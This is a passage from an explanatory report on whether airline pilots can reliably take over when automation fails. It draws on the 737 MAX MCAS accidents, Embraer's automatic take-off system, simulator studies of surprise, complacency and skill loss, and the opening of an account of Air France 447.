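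These expectations rested on assumptions that Boeing used for all its models and that were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the fault and could override it with normal control movements, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force and follow the procedures they had memorised.

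The classification affected the design because the certification guidance does not allow any single failure to have a catastrophic effect. If Boeing had assumed that pilots might not respond in time, it could not have let one faulty sensor trigger MCAS.

Boeing checked pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser at the rate and for the duration typical of MCAS and having pilots assess the result. It did not simulate the sensor fault behind the movement. A falsely high angle-of-attack reading also causes errors in the airspeed and altitude readings and sets off the stall warning. The pilots in the simulator therefore had one fault to deal with and no competing alerts.

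### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed.

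When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. The crew trimmed back, and MCAS acted again five seconds later. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The crew countered all but the last few movements fully. They countered those only in part, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

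A different crew had dealt with the same sensor fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several trim movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain used the cutout switches. When he switched the trim back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the trim out again and the crew completed the flight with manual trim. An off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them.

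Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual, so neither Lion Air crew could have learned about it there. In November 2018, the FAA ordered an expanded runaway-stabiliser procedure that described the effects of a faulty sensor. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore had more information than the Lion Air crews when they took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

Shortly after lift-off, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreements, and a general caution alert followed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain began to trim back three seconds after the movement stopped, 12 seconds after it began. When MCAS acted again, he fully countered the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first.

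The crew discussed the cutout switches and used them about 35 to 40 seconds after the first movement, according to the timeline in Ethiopia's preliminary report. This should have ended the emergency, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the column. The engines remained at take-off thrust, and the first officer reported that manual trim was not working. At high speed, air loads can make the trim wheel very hard to turn.

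About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, so the crew had probably switched the electric trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

### Whether the pilots could have been enough

The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts affect pilots' responses. Boeing also expected pilots to recognise the fault as the continuous runaway described in the procedure, but MCAS stopped after about ten seconds and paused when the pilots trimmed against it.

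A design that depends on a backup pilot is safe only if nearly all crews respond correctly, and the safety assessment has to examine whether they would. The previous Lion Air crew showed that the aircraft was recoverable, and in comments on Ethiopia's final report in 2022, American investigators maintained that the Ethiopian crew could also have recovered it by following existing procedures. They may be right, but that would not show that nearly all crews would do so.

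If dangerous MCAS activations were as frequent as the limit for a major failure allows, pilots could fail in only one case out of 10,000, by the same calculation as before. Two of these three crews failed. Three flights are too few to estimate the true failure rate, and investigators look hardest at flights that crash. But if the true rate had been one in 10,000, two failures from two separate sensor faults within five months would have been extremely unlikely.

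The case is especially hard for a backup pilot because MCAS worked as its designers had specified. A sensor falsely indicated the conditions in which MCAS was supposed to act, and a monitor that checked the same sensor against the same threshold would have missed the fault. Comparing the aircraft's two sensors would have exposed it before MCAS first moved the stabiliser, but MCAS did not compare them, so the pilots were the only safeguard. Their alerts described the effects of the bad sensor but did not identify MCAS or the action that would stop it.

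If a learned runway detector outputs a false position, the crew is in much the same situation as the MAX crews. They may have fewer signs that anything is wrong, because the MAX crews could feel that the control column was heavy.

### What changed after the accidents

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX wherever the company had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to unwanted control inputs, taking into account every alert that could accompany the fault. It also asked the FAA to have other airliner manufacturers do the same and to alert foreign authorities to the problem. Finally, it recommended that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, add them to its guidance, and set standards for systems that show crews which action to take first.

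The NTSB cited a joint FAA and industry study from 2002 that had found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but certification did not require them.

The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare the two angle-of-attack sensors and stay off if they disagreed. MCAS could act only once each time the angle of attack became high, and pilots could always overcome it with the control column. Crews also had to practise handling the fault in a simulator. The changes to MCAS made the aircraft less dependent on a quick response from the pilot, so Boeing did not have to show that pilots respond faster than the accidents suggest.

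Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to give the FAA more information about systems that can act on the flight controls without pilot input. It also set new rules for crew alerts and ordered an expert review of the assumptions about pilot response, including responses to several conflicting warnings.

Changes to the guidance have been slower. A General Aviation Manufacturers Association working group reviewed the recommendations that followed the accidents and made 15 of its own (GAMA, 2023). Its topics included pilot response time, assumptions about crews, and the choice of representative pilots for tests. The group proposed new design practices and possible updates to official guidance, so the work was still at the recommendation stage four years after the second accident. The FAA lists the 2014 circular,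 *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2*, with its one-second and three-second values, as active.

### Why an average is the wrong design figure

The authorities give one reaction time per phase of flight, without a spread or a description of the pilots or tasks it is based on. If that time is close to an average, a large share of pilots will be slower. Response times usually have a long tail on the slow side, because nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second, but a confused pilot can take a minute.

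The table compares two invented groups of pilots with the same average response time. In both groups, response times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for such data, in which the logarithm of the time has a bell-shaped distribution. The standard deviation of that logarithm is 0.2 in the consistent group and 0.6 in the varied one.

| | Consistent group | Varied group |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |
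| Half the pilots respond within | 2.9 s | 2.5 s |
| One pilot in 100 takes longer than | 4.7 s | 10 s |
| One pilot in 10,000 takes longer than | 6.2 s | 23 s |
| Share too late if the time budget is 5 s | 0.4% | 12% |

The typical pilot in the varied group is slightly faster, but this group takes longer than five seconds about 30 times as often. To limit failed takeovers to one in 10,000, a designer would need to allow 6 seconds for the first group and 23 for the varied group, a difference that the average does not show.

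The US House committee that investigated the 737 MAX reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Even if the assumed response is about four seconds, the safety of a design that relies on a backup pilot depends on outliers like this one.

Measuring the tail of the response-time distribution directly is nearly impossible. If every pilot in a test responds in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, where n is the number of independent trials. If 30 airline pilots were each tested once and all responded in time, the failure rate could still be about one in ten. Supporting a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and each pilot could contribute only a few because a fault is less surprising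 the second time. Researchers therefore have to estimate the tail from a fitted curve, and the estimate depends heavily on which curve they choose.

Researchers also have to decide which response to time. The Lion Air crew repeatedly trimmed against MCAS, so a study that timed only the first correct control input might have recorded a success, even though they never used the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but by then they also needed to restore the trim. Researchers setting a time budget need to measure how long pilots take to complete the action that ends the danger, and to count those who never complete it.

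### Automatic take-off on the Embraer E195-E2

Embraer's new automatic take-off system for the E195-E2 regional jet depends on the pilot during take-off, a phase for which the autopilot guidance gives no reaction time. Embraer announced on 30 November 2026 that Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, had certified the system. Daleo (2026), in *Brazil Certifies Embraer's Auto Takeoff System for E195-E2*, reports that the E195-E2 will be the first commercial aircraft with such a system and that LATAM will be the first operator.

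The crew lines up on the runway, arms the system, and engages the autopilot and autothrottle. As the aircraft accelerates, the pilots keep it on the centreline with help from automatic rudder commands. At rotation speed, the usual speed for lifting the nose, the system lifts it for them. According to FlightGlobal's *Embraer underlines safety aspects of automatic rotation and take-off system*, it first raises the nose only as far as it can without the tail striking the runway, then pitches up further once the aircraft is airborne. It also controls bank during the initial climb.

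Consistent rotation shortens the take-off, so airlines can carry more passengers or fuel from short runways. Embraer estimated in 2024 that the aircraft could fly up to 650 kilometres further from London City, according to UA.News' *Brazil certifies automatic takeoff system for Embraer E195-E2* (2026).

The FAA has not yet approved Embraer's automatic take-off system. Existing rules are based on a pilot flying the take-off, so in October the FAA proposed special conditions (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*). The conditions cover variation in rotation speed, which AVweb's *Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification* attributes to sensor inaccuracies and system tolerances. With both engines running, the largest expected variation must not lengthen the take-off by more than 1% of the distance in the flight manual. With one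 engine failed, the variation must not lengthen the take-off at all. The comment period ended on 27 November.

During Embraer's automated takeoff, the pilots make their standard calls, watch whether the aircraft follows the planned profile, and intervene if it does not, according to New Atlas' *World's first commercial airliner cleared for fully autonomous takeoff*. Embraer calls the system fail-passive, meaning that a single failure returns control to the pilot. The system uses three flight-control computers and four air-data sensors, which protect it against one bad reading better than MCAS was protected. Pilots receive half a day of classroom training.

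Public accounts of the system do not give the time a crew has to intervene, but it can be roughly estimated. Suppose the aircraft reaches rotation speed at 70 metres per second, the system does nothing, and the flight manual gives a take-off distance of 1,500 metres. With both engines running, that figure normally includes a 15% margin over the distance the aircraft needs to reach a height of 35 feet, so the margin here is about 195 metres. The aircraft would cover this in just under three seconds, which is longer than the two-second total for an approach but shorter than the four-second total for cruise.

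With an engine failed, the manual distance may include no such margin. Any delay then leaves the aircraft below 35 feet at the end of that distance, although it may still clear the runway safely. The crew usually can no longer stop, because rotation speed is at or above the speed beyond which they must continue.

Both crew members are alert during take-off and know exactly when the nose should rise, which helps the pilot respond. The remedy, pulling back on the controls, is familiar and also disengages the system, so the pilot does not have to find a switch or identify the fault.

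But the new procedure also trains pilots not to pull back on the controls. An Embraer executive told FlightGlobal that the one thing to focus on is letting the aircraft rotate itself. After hundreds of normal take-offs, a pilot whose aircraft stays on the runway has to recognise within a second or two that this time they need to pull.

The pilot has even less time if the system raises the nose too far. An aircraft pitching up at three degrees per second with three degrees of clearance left would strike its tail in one second, the minimum recognition time the FAA normally accepts for a sudden autopilot fault. The pilot cannot be the backup for that failure, so the redundant computers and sensors have to prevent it.

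## What simulator studies show about monitoring, surprise and manual skill

The fifth premise is that the pilot is attentive and skilled enough to take over. Pilots watching an automatic take-off have to concentrate only briefly, but a backup pilot on a long flight or a routine approach does not know whether or when a failure will come. Simulators let researchers give many pilots the same failure, with and without warning, and measure how they respond.

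### The task that automation leaves

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic reason for doubting the premise. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from cockpits. She argues that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to check that the automation is working and to take over if it isn't. People are poor at both tasks, and automation takes away the practice that would make them better.

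Checking requires sustained attention, and Bainbridge cites laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concludes that automatic alarms are needed to detect unlikely faults, and asks who will notice when the alarms themselves fail. This question matters for learned functions because the three monitors in the runway experiment together accepted about half of the detector's wrong answers.

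Taking over requires an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once can use only minimal information. She says the response to failures that develop within a few seconds has to be automatic. If that response can't be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, the process should not be built.

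Bainbridge also opposes graceful degradation. She wants automation to fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a growing fault hides the fault until it is beyond the operator's control. For example, an autopilot that holds a wing level hides a slowly worsening imbalance from the pilot. Her objection is weaker if the automation alerts the pilot at each stage of its degradation.

Her paper is an argument based on evidence from industrial plants and from laboratory tasks duller than flying an approach. Radio calls, checklists and a changing view give a pilot reasons to stay alert. Her claim that monitoring for rare faults is humanly impossible is probably too strong for pilots, but experiments show that airline pilots do miss things.

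### What pilots look at

Airline pilots watch the aircraft more closely than they watch its automation. In *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, Mumaw and Billman draw on a 2007 experiment in which Sarter and colleagues tracked the eyes of 20 experienced pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Each pilot flew a one-hour flight with several events in which the automation needed attention. The pilots often checked basic values such as speed and altitude, but looked much less at the displays that show the automation's mode. Many failed to confirm a mode they had just selected or to notice when the mode changed by itself.

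Some pilots looked at the mode display and still did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. Mumaw and Billman therefore warn that a glance at an indication does not prove that the pilot is aware of it. A pilot can also know something without having looked straight at it, so eye-tracking can overstate or understate a pilot's awareness.

The experiment covered one aircraft type and one flight. Its events also involved conventional automation, which correctly displays its mode to any pilot who reads it. When a learned runway detector reports the wrong position, there is no mode change for the pilot to notice.

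In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues (2021) studied what distinguishes pilots who monitor well. Pilots who completed the simulator tasks looked more at whichever display held the most relevant information, and switched between the flight and navigation displays as the task required. Looking in the right place may have helped them succeed, or they may have looked there because they already understood the problem. If understanding came first, teaching pilots a fixed scanning pattern would achieve little. Zaal and colleagues question how far anyone can identify such patterns and train pilots to use them.

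### Complacency and wandering thoughts

In this research, complacency means checking an automated function less often than its failures warrant, usually because the function has been reliable. *Effects of the automation level on gaze behavior*, a simulator study with airline pilots, lists complacency among the factors that make takeovers harder and cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. The review concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not remove it.

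Much of the evidence for complacency comes from simplified tasks. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers did flying tasks on a computer while an automated system monitored the engine readings. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The system failed far more often than any certified aircraft system does, so although the experiment shows how quickly people stop checking, it can't be used to estimate how often an airline pilot would miss a failure.

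Looking away from an automated function can be a sensible use of limited attention, even though the word "complacency" suggests carelessness. If the function gets into danger on one approach in 10,000 and radio calls need answering on every approach, a pilot has good reason to answer the radio. Telling pilots to watch more carefully does not change this, because they would almost always find nothing wrong.

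Pilots also use the time that automation frees to think about other things. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working 747-400 pilots in a simulator and asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, thoughts unrelated to the flight took up 20% of the time. The share fell to 11.7% when the pilots steered by hand with a flight director, which displays steering commands, and to 6.9% when they steered by hand without one. The shares may be higher on an ordinary flight, where no experimenter's questions remind pilots to pay attention.

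The time that automation frees can be useful if pilots spend it thinking about the flight. In an account of a related experiment by Casner and Schooler, the Flight Safety Foundation reports mixed findings from earlier research. Automation can relieve pilots of tedious control tasks and give them more time to think ahead, but some pilots in automated cockpits could not answer basic questions about the flight or say where they were.

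### More automation and slower recovery

Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 to test whether more automation makes takeovers worse, as it should if automation reduces attention. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but performed worse after it failed. The loss was most likely once the system went from only analysing information to recommending or choosing actions. On EASA's scale, that change happens within Level 1, well before a function steers the aircraft itself. Many of the pooled experiments used students and simple tasks, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

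A more recent experiment in air traffic control found an effect in the same direction. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had participants look for aircraft on conflicting paths with the help of an automated system that sometimes failed to resolve a conflict. Participants with the less automated version resolved the missed conflicts faster. The length of the delay cannot be applied to pilots, because they, unlike controllers, have to keep an aircraft in trim while they think.

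These results imply a trade-off for designers of landing functions. A function that only draws the runway on a display keeps the pilot in practice but leaves them the work the airline wanted to automate. Each further step in automation improves ordinary flights but makes the rare takeover harder, so the overall effect on safety depends on how often takeovers happen.

### Startle and surprise

An attentive pilot may still respond badly to something unexpected. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is a bodily reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, such as a bang, while surprise is a reaction to a mismatch between what a person expects and what is happening.

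Startle and surprise can occur separately. A loud alarm can startle a pilot who knows it is coming without surprising them. In the example of the airliner descending towards a wet runway, the guidance drifts gradually to the left, so the pilot may be surprised on looking up but not startled. A loud handover alert could then startle the pilot as well.

Startle rapidly raises stress, which can disturb both thinking and control movements. Surprise forces the pilot to find a new explanation before choosing an action. Landman and colleagues describe this as changing the "frame", the set of expectations and procedures through which a person interprets information. A pilot who believes the landing is going normally will first try to explain a strange reading as part of a normal landing. Changing the frame takes effort, and stress can disrupt it, so startle can make surprise worse.

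Researchers still do not know how intense or threatening an event must be before pilots startle, or which flight events cause startle and which cause surprise. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle and surprise* calls for studies of both questions. Designers therefore have little evidence for deciding how loud an alert should be so that pilots notice it without being startled.

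### The same failure with and without warning

Airline training often presents emergencies predictably. In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams tested whether pilots who handle a familiar exercise can handle the same emergency when it comes unexpectedly. They gave 18 airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator several abnormal events, including a stall and an engine failure on take-off, sometimes as in training and sometimes without the usual cues. The pilots responded consistently to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were slower, less appropriate and much more varied. Landman and colleagues point out as a weakness that the experimenters did not report checking whether the pilots had actually been surprised.

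Another experiment, by Schroeder and colleagues, found that surprised pilots had trouble applying the stall recovery they had learned. Schroeder told the Flight Safety Foundation that 40 airline 747 pilots took part. The researchers did not test the pilots on an expected stall for comparison, so part of the trouble may have come from poor stall skills in general.

Landman and colleagues designed their experiment to close these gaps. Twenty airline pilots, averaging almost 7,000 flying hours, flew a moving simulator at the Dutch research institute TNO. They first learned the FAA's recovery procedure and practised it on eight upsets. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not, and half had the expected version first. In the stall, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the trim moved to raise the nose without the pilots being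 told.

Before the expected stall, the researchers told the pilots that something would stall the aircraft at a landmark. Before the unexpected stall, they said that a new part of the experiment, about sensory illusions, had begun, and asked the pilots to climb at the landmark and pay attention to how the climb felt. Just before the landmark, they asked the pilots to rate their sickness on a scale beside the throttles, so the pilots were looking away from the instruments when the stall began.

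| Measure | Expected stall | Unexpected stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the autothrottle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose enough, for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average time to first control input | 2.0 s | 4.1 s |
| Average height lost | 1,508 ft | 1,693 ft |

Fourteen pilots met fewer of the four criteria when the stall was unexpected, six met the same number, and none met more. The pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 for the unexpected stall and 1.4 for the expected one. They rated their startle at only 4.3 for the unexpected stall, so surprise seems to be the main cause of the worse performance. One pilot said he had a different mental image of the task and had to switch.

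The delay is less clear evidence than the change in technique because, as Landman and colleagues acknowledge, participants spent some of the extra two seconds looking back at the instruments. But a backup pilot can also be looking elsewhere when a failure comes, and several participants called the distraction realistic. The average of 4.1 seconds is about twice the total assumed in certification guidance for a sudden fault on approach.

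Twenty response times provide almost no information about the slowest pilots. If the times for the unexpected stall follow a lognormal distribution, one pilot in 10,000 would take more than about 10 seconds. The same calculation gives about 9 seconds for the expected stall, even though the average time is half as long, because the times vary more relative to their average. Neither estimate is reliable enough to use in designing a time budget.

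The experiment can also be read more favourably, since all 20 pilots recovered from both stalls without losing too much height or gaining too much speed, and Landman and colleagues judged their overall performance adequate. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that researchers too readily treat variation in human performance as a liability, when technical solutions would rarely work without it. A pilot who levels the wings and lowers the nose at the same time departs from the prescribed order but may still recover the aircraft.

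For a backup pilot, the outcome matters more than the order of the steps, but the steps still matter because raising the nose again too soon can cause a second stall, and a pilot closer to the ground would have less height in which to recover. Pilots made many errors even when they expected the stall, so Landman and colleagues could not rule out that fully trained pilots would be less affected by surprise.

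### Which skills fade

Bainbridge expected that operators who only watch would lose their physical skills, especially their sense of when and how far to move a control. A former expert would then take over with a beginner's skill when the process probably needs unusual handling. Casner and colleagues found that pilots lose some flying skills much more than others.

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. The participants had kept most of their ability to read the instruments and move the controls, but their ability to remember procedures, keep track of position and recognise abnormal situations had declined much more.

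Casner and colleagues studied whether airline pilots, who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation, show the same pattern. Their 16 pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Eleven at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but only two practised with the flight director and autothrottle off as well. None practised navigating by the older radio beacons without the flight management computer.

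The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. During the arrival, they were off by more than 10 knots on 8% of their assigned speeds with full automation, 23% with the autopilot off, and 15% with the flight director off as well. The differences were not statistically significant. On the final approach, no pilot deviated from an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet.

Pilots controlled speed worst with partial automation. When they broke off the approach and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds while steering by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, but only 2 of 32 without the flight director. Discussing the arrival, Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may not fully understand the autothrottle when they use it without the autopilot. If so, a handover that returns only the steering to the pilot and leaves the autothrottle on could be harder to manage than one that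 returns everything.

The pilots did much worse when they navigated without the computer. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb away without an operationally significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. They knew how to operate the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next.

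The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and switched off the warnings that would normally have announced them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Worked out the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 left their altitude by more than 300 ft |
| Pilot's heading was off | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 left their heading |
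| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong. With the altimeter fault, most still followed the faulty altimeter until they had left their altitude, even though correct ones were in view. These included all five pilots who did not check another altimeter and seven of the eleven who did. With the airspeed fault, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust.

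The altimeter fault is the closest of these to a runway detector that reports the wrong position, because one source of information is wrong, others are right, and no alarm sounds. Thirteen pilots eventually diagnosed it, which would be a good result if a pilot had several minutes. The diagnosis would come too late for a pilot who is 300 feet above the ground and loses 300 feet before finding the cause.

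Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation mistakes (correlation 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (correlation 0.76). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that following the automation's work helps pilots keep these skills. That may be true, but poor concentration could also cause both the wandering thoughts and the mistakes. With 16 people, the first correlation could lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

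The reassuring result for hand-flying comes from 16 pilots who had all practised flying on basic instruments thoroughly early in their careers. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply if future training changes. Bainbridge made the same point in 1983, when she wrote that automated systems were relying on the skills of former manual operators. A pilot who trains on highly automated aircraft from the start may never develop the skill that these pilots kept.

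### Whether training helps

Practising unpredictable situations seems to help pilots deal with surprise. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that a second experiment had produced very promising results. Twenty airline pilots practised handling a damaged or faulty aircraft, half through varied, unpredictable exercises and half through exercises in a fixed order. In a later surprise test, which required them to apply what they had learned to a partly new situation, the group with varied practice performed better. That group was at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers had moved two instructors and another especially experienced pilot into the fixed-order group to balance the two groups.

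Landman's explanation is that pilots who don't know what is coming have to make sense of each event, and so build a better understanding of the aircraft. This fits Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies for working out faults, because trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. The same advice applies to a learned function, whose worst failures are likely to come from conditions missing from its operational design domain.

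However, the test came soon after the practice, so it did not show whether the gain would last until a pilot's first real takeover, which could be years later. Airline pilots typically return to the simulator every six to twelve months, but participants in the 1971 experiment had lost much of their procedural skill after four months.

Practice may not carry over fully even within a single session. In the 2017 experiment, Landman and colleagues had each pilot repeat one stall recovery until they lowered the nose fast and far enough to avoid a warning, which took two or three attempts on average. When the expected stall came shortly afterwards under different conditions, half of the pilots did not lower the nose enough to meet the criterion.

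In Casner and colleagues' experiment, pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings with their airline did no better on any of the three faults. The researchers suspect this practice didn't help because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

Training can teach the wrong habit. Pilots must respond at the first sign of a stall, but to practise recovering from a full stall they may have to fly past the warnings deliberately. *Negative transfer of training*, a TNO simulator study, tested whether practising this way does harm and found few significant differences between its training groups. It did suggest that the difference between stalls pilots enter at their own pace and stalls that surprise them may be a hazard. The equivalent mistake in takeover training would be to practise only handovers that an instructor announces.

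### Air taxis and learned functions

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 address pilots taking over from learned functions, and the best-documented recent work tests something else. In autumn 2025, DLR had 21 commercial pilots try an AI cockpit assistant in a simulator to study trust, workload and situational awareness (DLR, 2025). The assistant supports a crew that is still flying, so the pilots were not acting as its backup. Another project put 24 US Air Force test-pilot students in a Learjet, with and without an AI copilot, to measure their decisions and how they diagnosed ambiguous failures. The results were still pending when FlightGlobal reported on the project, and test-pilot students are unusually well prepared for problems in flight.

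Research on air taxis is mostly about whether automation makes them easier to fly. *Taming the Tilt* (2026), from DLR, describes controls for an aircraft whose wings tilt between hovering and forward flight. The researchers tested them in a moving simulator with a side stick that pushes back against the pilot's hand in some phases. They aimed to keep the pilot's workload low during the change between the two kinds of flight.

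*Rotary-wing vs. Fixed-wing* (2024) tested how quickly 28 aeroplane pilots and 11 helicopter pilots learn to fly such aircraft. After about two hours of simulator training, automation improved hovering and take-off even for the helicopter pilots, who already had experience of both manoeuvres. The researchers measured the last practice flight, so the result concerns learning to fly with the automation but gives little idea of how either group would cope if it stopped.

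*Piloted Simulation Evaluation of Augmented Control Modes and Mode Reversions* comes closest to testing a takeover. Its simulated air taxi normally holds its position or follows simple commands from the pilot. In the fault cases, it reverts to a more basic mode in which the pilot commands the aircraft's attitude and has to manage more of the flying. The aircraft still stabilises itself, so this is a milder change than losing the automation entirely.

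Studies of this kind usually assess handling qualities, meaning how easily and precisely a pilot can fly the aircraft. NASA uses this approach in a series of piloted evaluations that began in 2021. A good rating shows that the pilot can control the aircraft after a reversion. The fifth premise also requires a pilot who was thinking about something else to notice and understand the change, which handling ratings do not measure.

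Simplified controls make the skill problem worse in one respect. They are designed to require fewer skills, so operators will want to train new pilots for less time. Those pilots would lack the thorough early practice that seems to have preserved the 747 pilots' hand-flying skills. If a fault returned them to a mode they had hardly used, they would have to learn to fly in it during an emergency.

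Research on cars is further ahead, but it has not settled how much time to allow for a takeover either. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews a large literature on how long drivers take to resume control and what affects that time, but it offers only a qualitative relationship between takeover time, time budget and outcome as a starting point for further research. A car can also often slow down or stop while the driver works out what is happening.

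### How far simulator results apply to real flights

Pilots in simulator studies expect trouble. Casner and colleagues gave each pilot three instrument faults in a session of about five hours, whereas an airline pilot may go years without one. Landman and colleagues had to tell participants a false story about the experiment to surprise them, and one participant said he had left "performance mode" because he believed a new phase had begun. Pilots in most simulator studies probably never leave that mode, so the results likely overstate how well a real backup pilot would respond.

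The pilots also know that they cannot be hurt. Those in the stall experiment reported no significant increase in anxiety when the stall was unexpected. Landman and colleagues caution that the stress of a real emergency could severely affect recovery. Some sensations are also hard to reproduce. One pilot interviewed for *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* estimated that training recreates a false bodily sensation convincingly only 10 to 15% of the time.

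Other features of these experiments make pilots look worse than they are. Casner and colleagues disabled the warning system, chose an airport that most of the pilots did not know, and told the copilot not to point out problems or suggest solutions. On a real flight, a colleague who notices which altimeter is correct could end the emergency in seconds. In the TNO simulator, each pilot flew alone in a cockpit modelled on the Boeing 737, although only five of the 20 mainly flew that aircraft. A loss of 75 knots in five seconds is also rare.

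These limitations affect comparisons within an experiment less than they affect the error rates themselves. The same pilots flew the same odd stall in the same unfamiliar cockpit with and without warning, so the difference in their performance is good evidence that surprise affects how pilots respond. But the result does not show that 14 pilots in 20 would begin the recovery wrongly on an ordinary flight.

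For the backup pilot of a very reliable function, the larger problem is probably that simulator studies overstate performance. Experimenters can remove some of the artificial difficulties by providing a working alert and a second pilot, but no experiment of a few hours can recreate the effect of several hundred approaches on which nothing went wrong. The samples are also far too small to support the failure rates that certification requires. Even 20 recoveries out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of 14%.

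## Pilot takeovers in airline accidents and routine flights

Pilots on airline flights do not expect a failure, so evidence from these flights avoids the main weakness of simulator studies. But a takeover that ends in a crash gets an investigation report of several hundred pages, while a successful one may leave only a line in a maintenance log. Interpreting the failures therefore requires some estimate of how many takeovers succeed.

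### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 carrying 228 people was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. It was at 35,000 feet near the equator, in cloud and turbulence. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

An A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation authority, ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The measured speeds dropped and no longer agreed, so the computers rejected them and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to alternate law, a mode in which the computers no longer prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft.

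| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | An alarm sounds. The flying pilot takes over, corrects a roll to the right and pulls the nose up |
| 5 to 8 s | The stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
| 11 s | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left airspeed display is correct again, and shows about 50 knots less than before |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The flying pilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
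| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

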